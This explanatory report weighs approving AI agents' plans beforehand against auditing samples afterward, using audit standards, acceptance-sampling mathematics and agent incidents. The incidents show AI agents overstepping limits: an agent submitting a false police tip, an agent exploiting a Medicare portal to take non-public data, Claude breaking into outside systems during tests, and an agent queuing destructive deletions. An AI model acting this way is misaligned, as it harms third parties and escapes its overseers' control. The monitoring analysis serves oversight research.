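# Approving AI-Generated Plans Before Execution or Auditing a Sample Afterward

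## What it means to check a plan before it runs or afterward

An organisation that lets an AI system plan and carry out work must decide when to check that work. A *plan* is an action or sequence of actions proposed before any of it happens. Both "Refund order 4417 in full and write to the customer" and a schedule of four hundred steps are plans. *Ex ante approval* is a check that a plan must pass before it may run. *Ex post audit* is a check of a plan and its results after it has run, often using only a sample of plans.

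Other fields faced this choice long before AI and have their own terms for it. Public auditors speak of pre-audit and post-audit, the terms used in *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the basic text of INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices. Accountants speak of preventive controls, which aim to keep an undesirable event from happening, and detective controls, which identify it afterward and alert management. Washington State's Office of Financial Management (2026) uses the accountants' terms and adds that managers should weigh a control's cost against the likelihood and impact of the risk. For AI agents, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "pre-facto" with "post-facto" validation.

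### Generating, evaluating and executing

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to query a database, send an email or issue a payment. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a common way to build one. A planner, usually a large model, turns a request into a structured list of steps. An executor, which may be a smaller model or ordinary code, carries out the steps one at a time. The builder can add a verifier, which may be a person, a second model or a set of fixed rules, to inspect the plan before the executor starts. If the verifier is a model, the paper recommends using a different prompt or a different model from the planner's, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake. For critical or irreversible steps, such as a financial transaction or a write to a live database, it recommends that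 the agent stop and wait for a person.

Drexler had described a more general version in a 2023 essay on "open agencies". Generative models propose many plans, independent critics help select among them, other agents implement the chosen one, and most proposals are discarded. Drexler says that these are roles, and that one large model could fill all of them. So a company can treat the planner and evaluator as separate components even when both are the same model, with the same blind spots.

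Some agents never produce a full plan. In the ReAct design (short for "reason and act"), the agent picks one action, looks at the result, and picks the next. A reviewer can either approve individual actions without seeing where they lead or audit the whole run afterward.

A model can generate another plan for almost nothing, but a person needs about as long to check the ten-thousandth plan as the first, so review becomes the main expense as the number of plans grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this asymmetry, in which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost to automate, while human time limits how far the cost to verify can fall.

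### A company with 10,000 plans a day

A company's AI agent might carry out 10,000 back-office plans a day for refunds, record changes, messages and payments. Staff could approve every plan before it runs, or let them all run and audit 5%, or 500, afterward. At two minutes per plan, full approval takes about 333 hours of reading a day, the work of about 42 people, while the audit takes under 17 hours.

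The company is invented, but its volume is ordinary. Unilever receives about 2 million orders a year (some 5,500 a day) as emails, PDFs, spreadsheets and photos of paper forms, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). In the pilot markets, agents process 95% of orders without human involvement. Other firms divide the work between agents and people by type of decision. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW's Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) describes how agents at the benefits administrator WTW pass employees' choices to the vendors that set up their coverage, while human analysts make the final decision on eligibility and coverage.

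Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to the software firm Cosmic, Anthropic found that back-office automation made up 9.1% of tool calls, that 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If each of the company's 10,000 daily plans counts as one action, that rate would give 80 irreversible plans a day. The true number is probably higher, because half of the calls in Anthropic's data came from software engineering, and an agent that sends messages and payments has more chances to take irreversible actions.

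### Catching a fault, and blocking a sound plan

The *catch rate* is the chance that a reviewer recognises the fault in a faulty plan. Reviewers can miss faults, so reviewing every plan before it runs does not guarantee that every faulty one is stopped. The catch rate can also differ before and after a plan runs. Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it much easier to judge what an action did than to judge the proposal, especially when the proposal is computer code. For example, a plan to refund order 4417 may look fine on an approval screen, but the ledger the next morning may show two refunds for that order.

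*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues instead for checking actions before they run, because tests run afterward miss damage to parts of a file they do not cover, a reviewing model may miss a subtly wrong edit, and a person cannot audit every action of a fast agent. The last objection applies equally to a person approving every action beforehand, and the paper proposes a fixed program that inspects each command or file edit before it runs.

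Checking plans beforehand has its own drawback, *false rejection*, which means blocking a plan that should have gone ahead. *Look Before You Leap* treats this as a minor loss, since the agent learns of the refusal and can try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work and which controls reach them, counts evidence of non-execution among the things that make a retry safe. A refused plan has not run, so retrying a refused payment does not pay anyone twice. This argument works well for file edits but less well for a supplier's invoice due at five o'clock, because the delay could make the payment late.

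### What the company can still repair

*Reversibility* is the share of the harm that the company can undo once it finds the error, and it usually shrinks with time. The *recovery window* is the period in which the company can still undo or contain the harm. *Detection delay* is the time between the action and the discovery that it was wrong. If a bank will recall a transfer only within two days and the auditors read Monday's payments on Friday, they will find any errors too late for the bank to recall those payments.

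Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent (or whoever it acts for) has the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An undo button alone does not meet any of these conditions. In their file experiments, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edit every time there was one. Most of the company's record changes could meet the conditions if the software keeps old versions. A mistaken refund is at best compensable, because the company has to ask for the money back and may not get all of it. A message to an outsider is irreversible even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may have read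 it.

Waghmare and Sufi also drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. Anthropic's 0.8% is much lower, but it counts uses of tools rather than kinds of tool, and most of those uses may be harmless look-ups. The draft labels are also uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe.

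*Maximum harm* is the worst loss that a single action can cause. A company can lower it without reading any plans, for instance by preventing the agent from paying out more than $500. Patil and colleagues call this kind of limit *damage confinement* and propose it for actions that can't be undone.

An error is *self-revealing* if someone affected will notice and report it without an audit, and *silent* otherwise. Either type can be reversible or irreversible, so there are four kinds of error.

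| | Someone affected reports it | Nobody affected reports it |
|---|---|---|
| **The company can undo it** | The agent refunds $30 too little. The customer complains and gets the rest. | The agent refunds $30 too much. The customer keeps quiet, though the company could still reclaim the money if it knew. |
| **The company cannot undo it** | The agent emails one customer's account details to another, who writes back to point it out. | The agent sends a supplier's confidential bid to a rival, who reads it and keeps quiet. |

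The two refunds are wrong in the same way but in opposite directions, one too low and the other too high. A company that counts complaints will hear about nearly all of the underpayments and hardly any of the overpayments, so it may conclude that its agent tends to refund too little.

Silent errors are common enough to matter. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible when the user does not catch it or react to it, and notes that the user may even thank the AI. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in human-agent interaction, codes 152 of 695 cases as failures that went undetected. The real share is probably larger, because a case could enter the collection only if somebody eventually found out about it. In one case, an academic outside the firm involved found the errors after publication.

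The company also cannot rely on the agent to report its own problems. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded, so some of the 58.8% are probably false alarms rather than detections of the wrong value.

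### Random samples, targeted samples and full review

The *sampling fraction* is the share of completed plans that auditors examine, which is 5% in the example. It is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditors chose those plans.

In a random sample, every completed plan has the same chance of selection. The company can therefore estimate the error rate for all 10,000 plans, with a precision that depends mainly on how many plans it examines. A targeted sample consists of suspicious cases, such as payments to new accounts or refunds well above the usual size. If the selection criteria are good, reviewers find more errors per hour of work. But the error rate among suspicious plans can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest, and anyone who learns the criteria can avoid meeting them. Reviewing every plan afterward takes about as much reading as approving every plan beforehand, but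 no plan has to wait for review.

Real audits mix targeted and random selection. Suppose the company's 500 audited plans include 400 that were flagged and 100 chosen at random. The sampling fraction is still 5%, but only the 100 random plans give a straightforward estimate of the agent's overall performance. INTOSAI accepts that an audit can rarely cover everything, and asks auditors to select samples according to a given model and make them large enough to judge the quality of financial management. Approval can also be selective, as when only payments above $1,000 need staff approval.

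### Four things a check can do

A check can prevent a harmful action, deter it, undo it, or teach the planner to do better. The Lima Declaration describes similar purposes for audits. It says that pre-audit can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs responsibility, because an auditor who approves a payment shares in the decision. It says that post-audit makes clear who is responsible, can lead to compensation for damage, and can keep breaches from recurring.

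Approval prevents losses directly, because a blocked payment never leaves the account. This is presumably why GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US federal audit office's rules for agency managers, puts preventive controls first. INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit offices, calls auditing afterward indispensable, whether or not an institution also audits beforehand. The two positions are compatible because GAO is addressing the managers who run the payments, while INTOSAI is addressing the outside auditors who examine them.

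A sampled audit comes too late to prevent the actions it examines, and it leaves 9,500 of the company's plans unread each day. Auditors can undo faults they find in the 500 plans they read. If they find a wrong tax code, for example, they can also search the records for every other plan that used it. Otherwise, the audit can affect the unread plans only through teaching or deterrence.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) offers some evidence on how checking results teaches people what to check for beforehand. It analyses eight weeks of failures in one working agent system, which had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. They prevented none of the new kinds of incident in advance, but blocked 87% from recurring. A person reading the output was best at detecting new problems. The study covers only one system over a short period, and the advance checks were rules rather than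 people approving plans, so it does not show that human approval would have failed too. It does suggest that automatic approval can catch only the kinds of fault that people have already found, so people need to keep checking results to find new ones.

*Deterrence* is the effect that possible detection and penalty have on behaviour, including behaviour that nobody audits. It works only on someone who expects an audit and wants to avoid the penalty. The company's customers can be deterred, since a customer who knows that auditors read some refund claims may hesitate to make a false one. The vendor that supplies the agent can be deterred too, if the contract makes it pay for faults. It is much less clear whether an AI planner can be. Deterrence can reduce honest mistakes by any planner only to the extent that more care would have avoided them.

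### Keeping timing apart from sampling

Evidence on the choice comes from ten settings: AI agents now in use, factory inspection, financial auditing, tax enforcement, nuclear safeguards, health insurance, hospital treatment, the review of medical cases, software review, and experiments on AI agents. In each setting, people have had to decide when and how much to check, and have left some record of the results. The settings also differ in ways that should matter to the choice, including whether a mistake can be reversed and whether anyone affected will report it. For example, a factory can recall a faulty batch, but a hospital cannot undo a dose of radiation. Patients will complain if they are refused treatment, but taxpayers who hide cash income will not report themselves.

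Few of these settings offer a clean comparison. If the company moves from approving every plan in advance to auditing 5% afterward, it changes both when reviewers look and how many plans they read. If losses then rise, the company cannot tell from the totals whether to blame the delay or the 9,500 plans that nobody reads. To find out, it would have to change one thing at a time, such as by reading all 10,000 plans the day after they run, or by reviewing a random 500 in advance and letting the rest run unread. Organisations seldom do this, and when they change the timing of a check, they often change the reviewers and the penalties too.

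## Approval prompts, logs and late discovery in AI agents now in use

A language model can issue a refund only by writing a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text such as "refund, order 4417, $62", which ordinary software reads and carries out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the *harness*. The harness stores the passwords, controls which tools the model can use and keeps the records, so it is the natural place for a check.

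### Holding a tool call, or reading about it later

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe two ways to place the check, the first of which they call *prospective*. Suppose the company's agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an outside address. The harness holds the call and passes it to a checking program, with the agent's identity, a record of what the agent has done so far on the task, and any relevant facts about the company's other agents. The program applies the company's rules and allows the call, refuses it, or sends it to a person, in which case the agent waits for the answer. The harness runs the call only after approval, and it logs the decision and the result.

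In *retrospective* mode the email goes out at once. The harness logs the call and its result, and a program or a person evaluates the log later. Kaptein and colleagues say that this evaluation can raise alerts, support audits and show how an agent tends to behave, but that it can't prevent the action it examines, so they treat it as a fallback. Sometimes it is the only option, because a company that rents an agent from another firm may receive the logs but have no way to pause the agent. The company can still use what it learns from the logs to change the rules that an agent must pass before its next task.

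The record of earlier steps matters because an action that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both routine, but an agent that sends an email after reading the database may be leaking data, and a person who sees only the prompt for the email can't tell.

The paper also gives a formula for the check. Each rule assigns a proposed action a probability, between 0 and 1, that running it would break that rule. For rules with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the overall score is

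*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If one rule gives the email 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This calculation is exact only when the rules fail independently, which is doubtful for two rules that react to the same confidential file. The company chooses the scores at which the harness refuses an action or asks a person. It tries to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed limit.

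Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so their ranking of the two modes does not show how many bad actions a real reviewer would recognise. They also assume that every action passes through the harness. An agent that can write and run code might contact an email service directly, and either kind of monitoring can miss actions.

Agent developers seem to document their logs better than their checkpoints. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public sources, mostly research papers, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring records. Only 6 clearly described where the agent stops for a check, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action. The sources were not a random sample, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

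### How people answer approval prompts

The most detailed usage figures are Anthropic's, for its own coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to require a person to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the approval prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

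People at work may catch more than these rates suggest. The testers were in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with its own product. But the decline within a session is harder to explain by the low stakes, since they were just as low at the start.

If the company's staff read all 10,000 plans beforehand and recognise 5% of the faulty ones, they find as many faults as a perfect auditor who reads a random 5% afterward, but they do twenty times as much reading. However, the faults that staff find beforehand are stopped before they do any harm.

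Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that a plan arrives once, while the user is thinking about the task, whereas permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times. Another is that users reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, which has little to do with catching dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans.

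Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules are broad enough to let through almost anything. People seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. In its earlier study of agents' autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

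The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. So they were still paying attention, but had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in during the task. Interrupting can change the later steps of a plan but not a step that has already run. This kind of check also suits software better than most work, because a programmer can test the code before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

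Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks, appearing in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. The finding that 0.8% of actions were irreversible is also uncertain, because Claude estimated that share and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

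### Replacing the person with a classifier

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its paid Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier model checks each tool call before it runs and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

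This is still approval of every action before it runs, but by a classifier instead of a person. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that it had let through, so using both would have stopped 943. Willison, who writes about software and AI, agrees that constant requests to click "OK" don't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still misses 11%.

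Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

Some of the actions the classifier stopped inside Anthropic would have been hard to undo. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes on roughly two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. An audit the next morning would have easily found the damage but could not have restored the lost work.

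False rejections are harder to assess. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that the classifier refuses something in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But the figure doesn't separate refusals of dangerous commands from refusals of sound ones.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with the testers' poor result as long as such requests are rare, because someone who gets two prompts a day is better able to think about them than someone answering a fiftieth.

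### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July the model submitted the form for a real case and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

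Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a secondary account and the only source here that dates the discovery. Based on these dates, the detection delay was 72 days, and Anthropic took another 9 days to tell the police.

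By then the police could still label the tip as false, and the spam filter had kept anyone from acting on it. If a detective had read the tip in July and questioned someone or called the victim's family, a correction in October could not have undone that. The time available to correct the tip probably depended on how quickly the police read their tips, which would usually be within days.

Prior approval would plausibly have stopped this action. The whole fault was visible in a single proposed step, a made-up statement to the police about a real killing, and a reviewer would have needed no technical knowledge to refuse it. A tired reviewer might still have approved it. A fixed rule blocking form submissions on outside websites would have been more dependable because it needs no reviewer. The model had been instructed not to submit anything destructive, as Novaknown's headline indicates. Kaptein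 and colleagues note that such an instruction makes a bad action less likely, but only a check outside the model can block one.

Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the world. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That lowers the maximum harm of a test without anyone having to approve or audit its steps.

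### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file.

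Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, did not detect the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity because of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed in the logs for longer.

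OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

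| | False tip in Philadelphia | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The developer discovers it | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
| The developer tells the agency | 7 October, 9 days after discovery | 10 September, at least 29 days after discovery |

OpenAI's systems read the data and nobody can undo that, but the loss was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the files held aggregated medical statistics and no individual's records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the impact relatively minor and the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable. The flaw in the server was a more lasting danger, because it was still there in September and someone with worse intentions could have found it. Services Australia could have fixed it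 at any time if it had known. OpenAI knew for the last four weeks before the email and the agency did not, so faster log review would not have shortened that part of the delay.

Reviewing the agent's plan beforehand would probably not have prevented the breach, because "research medical spending" is a reasonable plan. The problem was in individual requests that the agent devised while carrying it out. A security specialist would plausibly have refused those requests, but an ordinary reviewer might have seen only a long web address. OpenAI could not have had a specialist review each of billions of runs. An automatic check that blocks commands aimed at outside servers is the more realistic form of prior approval here.

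### What a search of the logs can miss

Developers made both discoveries by reading their own records, and neither affected agency had noticed anything. An audit was probably the only way to find these silent errors, so it matters how thorough such audits are.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It had used an AI agent to gather the transcripts, and the search missed a set that also had access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while preparing material for METR, an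 outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in that had happened in January, more than six months earlier.

The first search failed because it did not include the relevant transcripts, so neither a better reader nor a higher sampling fraction within the same set would have helped. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

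A company with automated readers can therefore search all of its logs, so the sampling fraction that limits human auditors matters less. But a complete search in September still comes months after a break-in in January. Anthropic has since begun doing part of this check while agents are working. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

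### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of check, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An agent that refunds online orders would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The article does not generally require anyone to approve each action in advance. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A company could satisfy the general rule with approval prompts, but if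 its staff approve dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did, it would be hard to call the oversight effective.

Articles 12 and 72 deal with what happens afterward. Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Neither article sets a sampling fraction or a maximum detection delay.

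Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March 2026, say the rules for high-risk systems take effect in August 2026, the main date in the original Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. On that timetable, none of the three articles is binding yet.

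The Act also sets a minimum period for keeping logs, generally six months. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and was discovered in August, so a company that deleted its logs after the minimum period could have had no logs of it left to search.

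## Inspecting every item, a sample or none in factories

Much of the mathematics of how many items to check comes from Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for AT&T and was already inspecting samples of its products early in the twentieth century. *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter of a textbook on quality control, says that Harold Dodge, an engineer there, began to wonder how many samples an inspector needed from a batch of material. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to give the buyer a fixed level of protection at the lowest inspection cost. Shop engineers wanted simple arithmetic, so Dodge and Romig put their results into tables. During the Second World War the US Army adopted similar tables for munitions, since some tests destroy the item and can't be run on every one.

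Their method, *acceptance sampling*, combines elements of approving plans and auditing a sample. An inspector checks a sample after the factory has made the goods, and the whole batch, or *lot*, is held until the result shows whether to approve it for use. A company could treat some of its AI agent's work this way by holding 2,000 refunds in a queue while staff read 125 of them. The same calculations apply to a sample of refunds that have already gone out, but a bad result can no longer stop the rest.

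### How a sampling plan works

A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size *n* and the acceptance number *c*. The inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if no more than *c* are defective. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes a version in which the inspector checks every remaining item in a failed lot and replaces the defective ones.

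Sampling carries two risks. The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a lot that is worse than the buyer can tolerate. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting an entire lot whose quality is acceptable.

Dodge and Romig show how the two risks affect the workload. A buyer receives lots of 1,000 items and wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. Normally only 0.45% of the items are defective. Several plans give the required protection:

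| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average number of items inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample requires the most inspection. It allows no defects, so more than a quarter of normal lots fail, and the inspector then has to check the other 925 items in each. The middle plan requires the least inspection of those that meet the requirement.

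The inspector uses the number of defects in the sample to decide what to do with the lot, not to estimate its quality. If there are two defects, the inspector accepts the lot, and if there are three, the inspector checks the rest. A company that reads a sample of its agent's plans and files a report on the error rate is doing something different, because nothing happens to the unread plans.

### A plan for 2,000 refunds

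Two current standards, the American ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1, grew out of the US military's tables. The user looks up the lot size and the *acceptance quality level*, the highest defect rate that buyer and seller have agreed to tolerate. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of the same textbook, for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a level of 1.5%, both standards normally call for a sample of 125 and for accepting the lot if the sample has no more than 5 defects.

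If a fraction *p* of the items is defective, the chance that the lot passes is

*P*(accept) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *c*.

Each term is the chance of finding exactly *k* defects, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. A graph of the sum against *p* is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*. A few points on the curve show what would happen if the company held 2,000 refunds and read 125. The last column applies the standards' "tightened" plan, which has the same sample size but allows only 3 defects.

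| Share of refunds that are wrong | Chance that the lot passes, normal plan | Chance that the lot passes, tightened plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 99% | 88% |
| 3% | 83% | 48% |
| 5% | 40% | 12% |
| 7.5% | 9% | 1% |

At the agreed level of 1.5%, the producer's risk is about 1%. But the normal plan doesn't protect the company well against a moderate rise in errors. A lot with twice the agreed rate, or 60 wrong refunds, still passes five times out of six. A larger sample or a double sample would make the curve steeper. In a double sample, the inspector draws a second group only if the first gives a doubtful result. Under the matching double plan in the American standard, the inspector first checks 80 items, accepts the lot if there are 2 defects or fewer, rejects it if there are 5 or more, and checks another 80 if there are 3 or 4.

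The standards also make up for a weak single sample by using the results from earlier lots to decide how strictly to inspect later ones. Brown and Rutemiller describe an earlier military version in which the inspector moves to the tightened plan if two out of five consecutive lots fail, and returns to the normal one after five consecutive lots pass. If tightened inspection lasts for ten consecutive lots, sampling must stop. A supplier with poor quality therefore gets more and more lots back, and *Attribute Sampling Plans* treats the expense of these returns as the main reason suppliers improve.

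A lot that passes can still contain faults. At an error rate of 1.5%, 30 of the 2,000 refunds are wrong, and the company will nearly always release the lot. In 1996 the US Department of Defense issued a separate standard in which the acceptance number is always zero, reasoning that a buyer committed to continuous improvement shouldn't agree to any level of defects. Under that standard, one defect in the sample is enough to fail the lot, but a lot can still pass if its defects are outside the sample.

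### How long a rare fault can go unseen

If a fraction *p* of plans is faulty and auditors examine *n* of them at random, each audited plan is sound with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose one in every 10,000 of the company's plans contains a particular fault, such as a payment to a closed account. With 500 audits a day, the auditors have about a 5% chance of seeing the fault on a given day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they must read about 30,000 plans, which takes 60 days. By then the agent will have carried out 600,000 plans, about 60 of them with the fault.

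The figure of 60 doesn't depend on how rare the fault is. Each faulty plan has a 5% chance of landing in the sample, so it takes about 60 of them to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the fault occurs in one plan in 1,000, those 60 occur in six days instead of sixty. In general, the number needed is about 3 divided by the sampling fraction. A company that wants to catch a new kind of fault before it has happened ten times would have to audit roughly 30% of its plans. If auditors recognise only half the faults they see, all of these numbers double.

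Reading all 10,000 plans would give a 95% chance of meeting the one-in-10,000 fault within three days.

The reverse calculation is useful when auditors have found no faults. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications. Under this *rule of three*, if an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. The rule follows from the detection formula, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 500 clean audits, the company can reasonably say that no more than 0.6% of its plans are faulty, which could still mean up to about 60 faulty plans a day. Financial auditors reason similarly when they choose how many transactions to test.

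### When the cheapest choice is all or nothing

The tables help an inspector choose a sample, but only after the buyer has decided to take one. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) attributes the "all-or-none rule" to *Out of the Crisis*, a book by W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who taught quality control in the United States and Japan. Under certain conditions, the lowest total cost comes from inspecting either every item or none, rather than a sample.

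The derivation is short. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one item and *k*₂ the cost of letting a defective one through. Inspecting an item costs *k*₁. Leaving it alone costs *k*₂ with probability *p*, or *pk*₂ on average. If the inspector checks a fraction *f* of the items, the average cost per item is

*fk*₁ + (1 − *f*)*pk*₂.

This cost changes in a straight line as *f* increases, so it is lowest at one end. Inspecting everything is cheapest if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting nothing is cheapest if *p* is smaller. Inspecting a sample is never cheaper than both, and it costs the same as them only when *p* equals *k*₁/*k*₂. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, which predates *Out of the Crisis*, also showed that, under certain conditions, a factory with several production stages does best to inspect the whole batch or none of it at each stage.

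Suppose that a two-minute review costs the company $1 and that a faulty plan costs it $50. The threshold is then 1/50, or 2%. With 10,000 plans a day, the daily cost of review and losses together would be:

| Faulty plans | Review none | Review 5% | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $5,250 | $10,000 |
| 3% | $15,000 | $14,750 | $10,000 |

In each row, the 5% review costs more than the cheaper of the other two options, so a fixed sample is never the best choice on these numbers.

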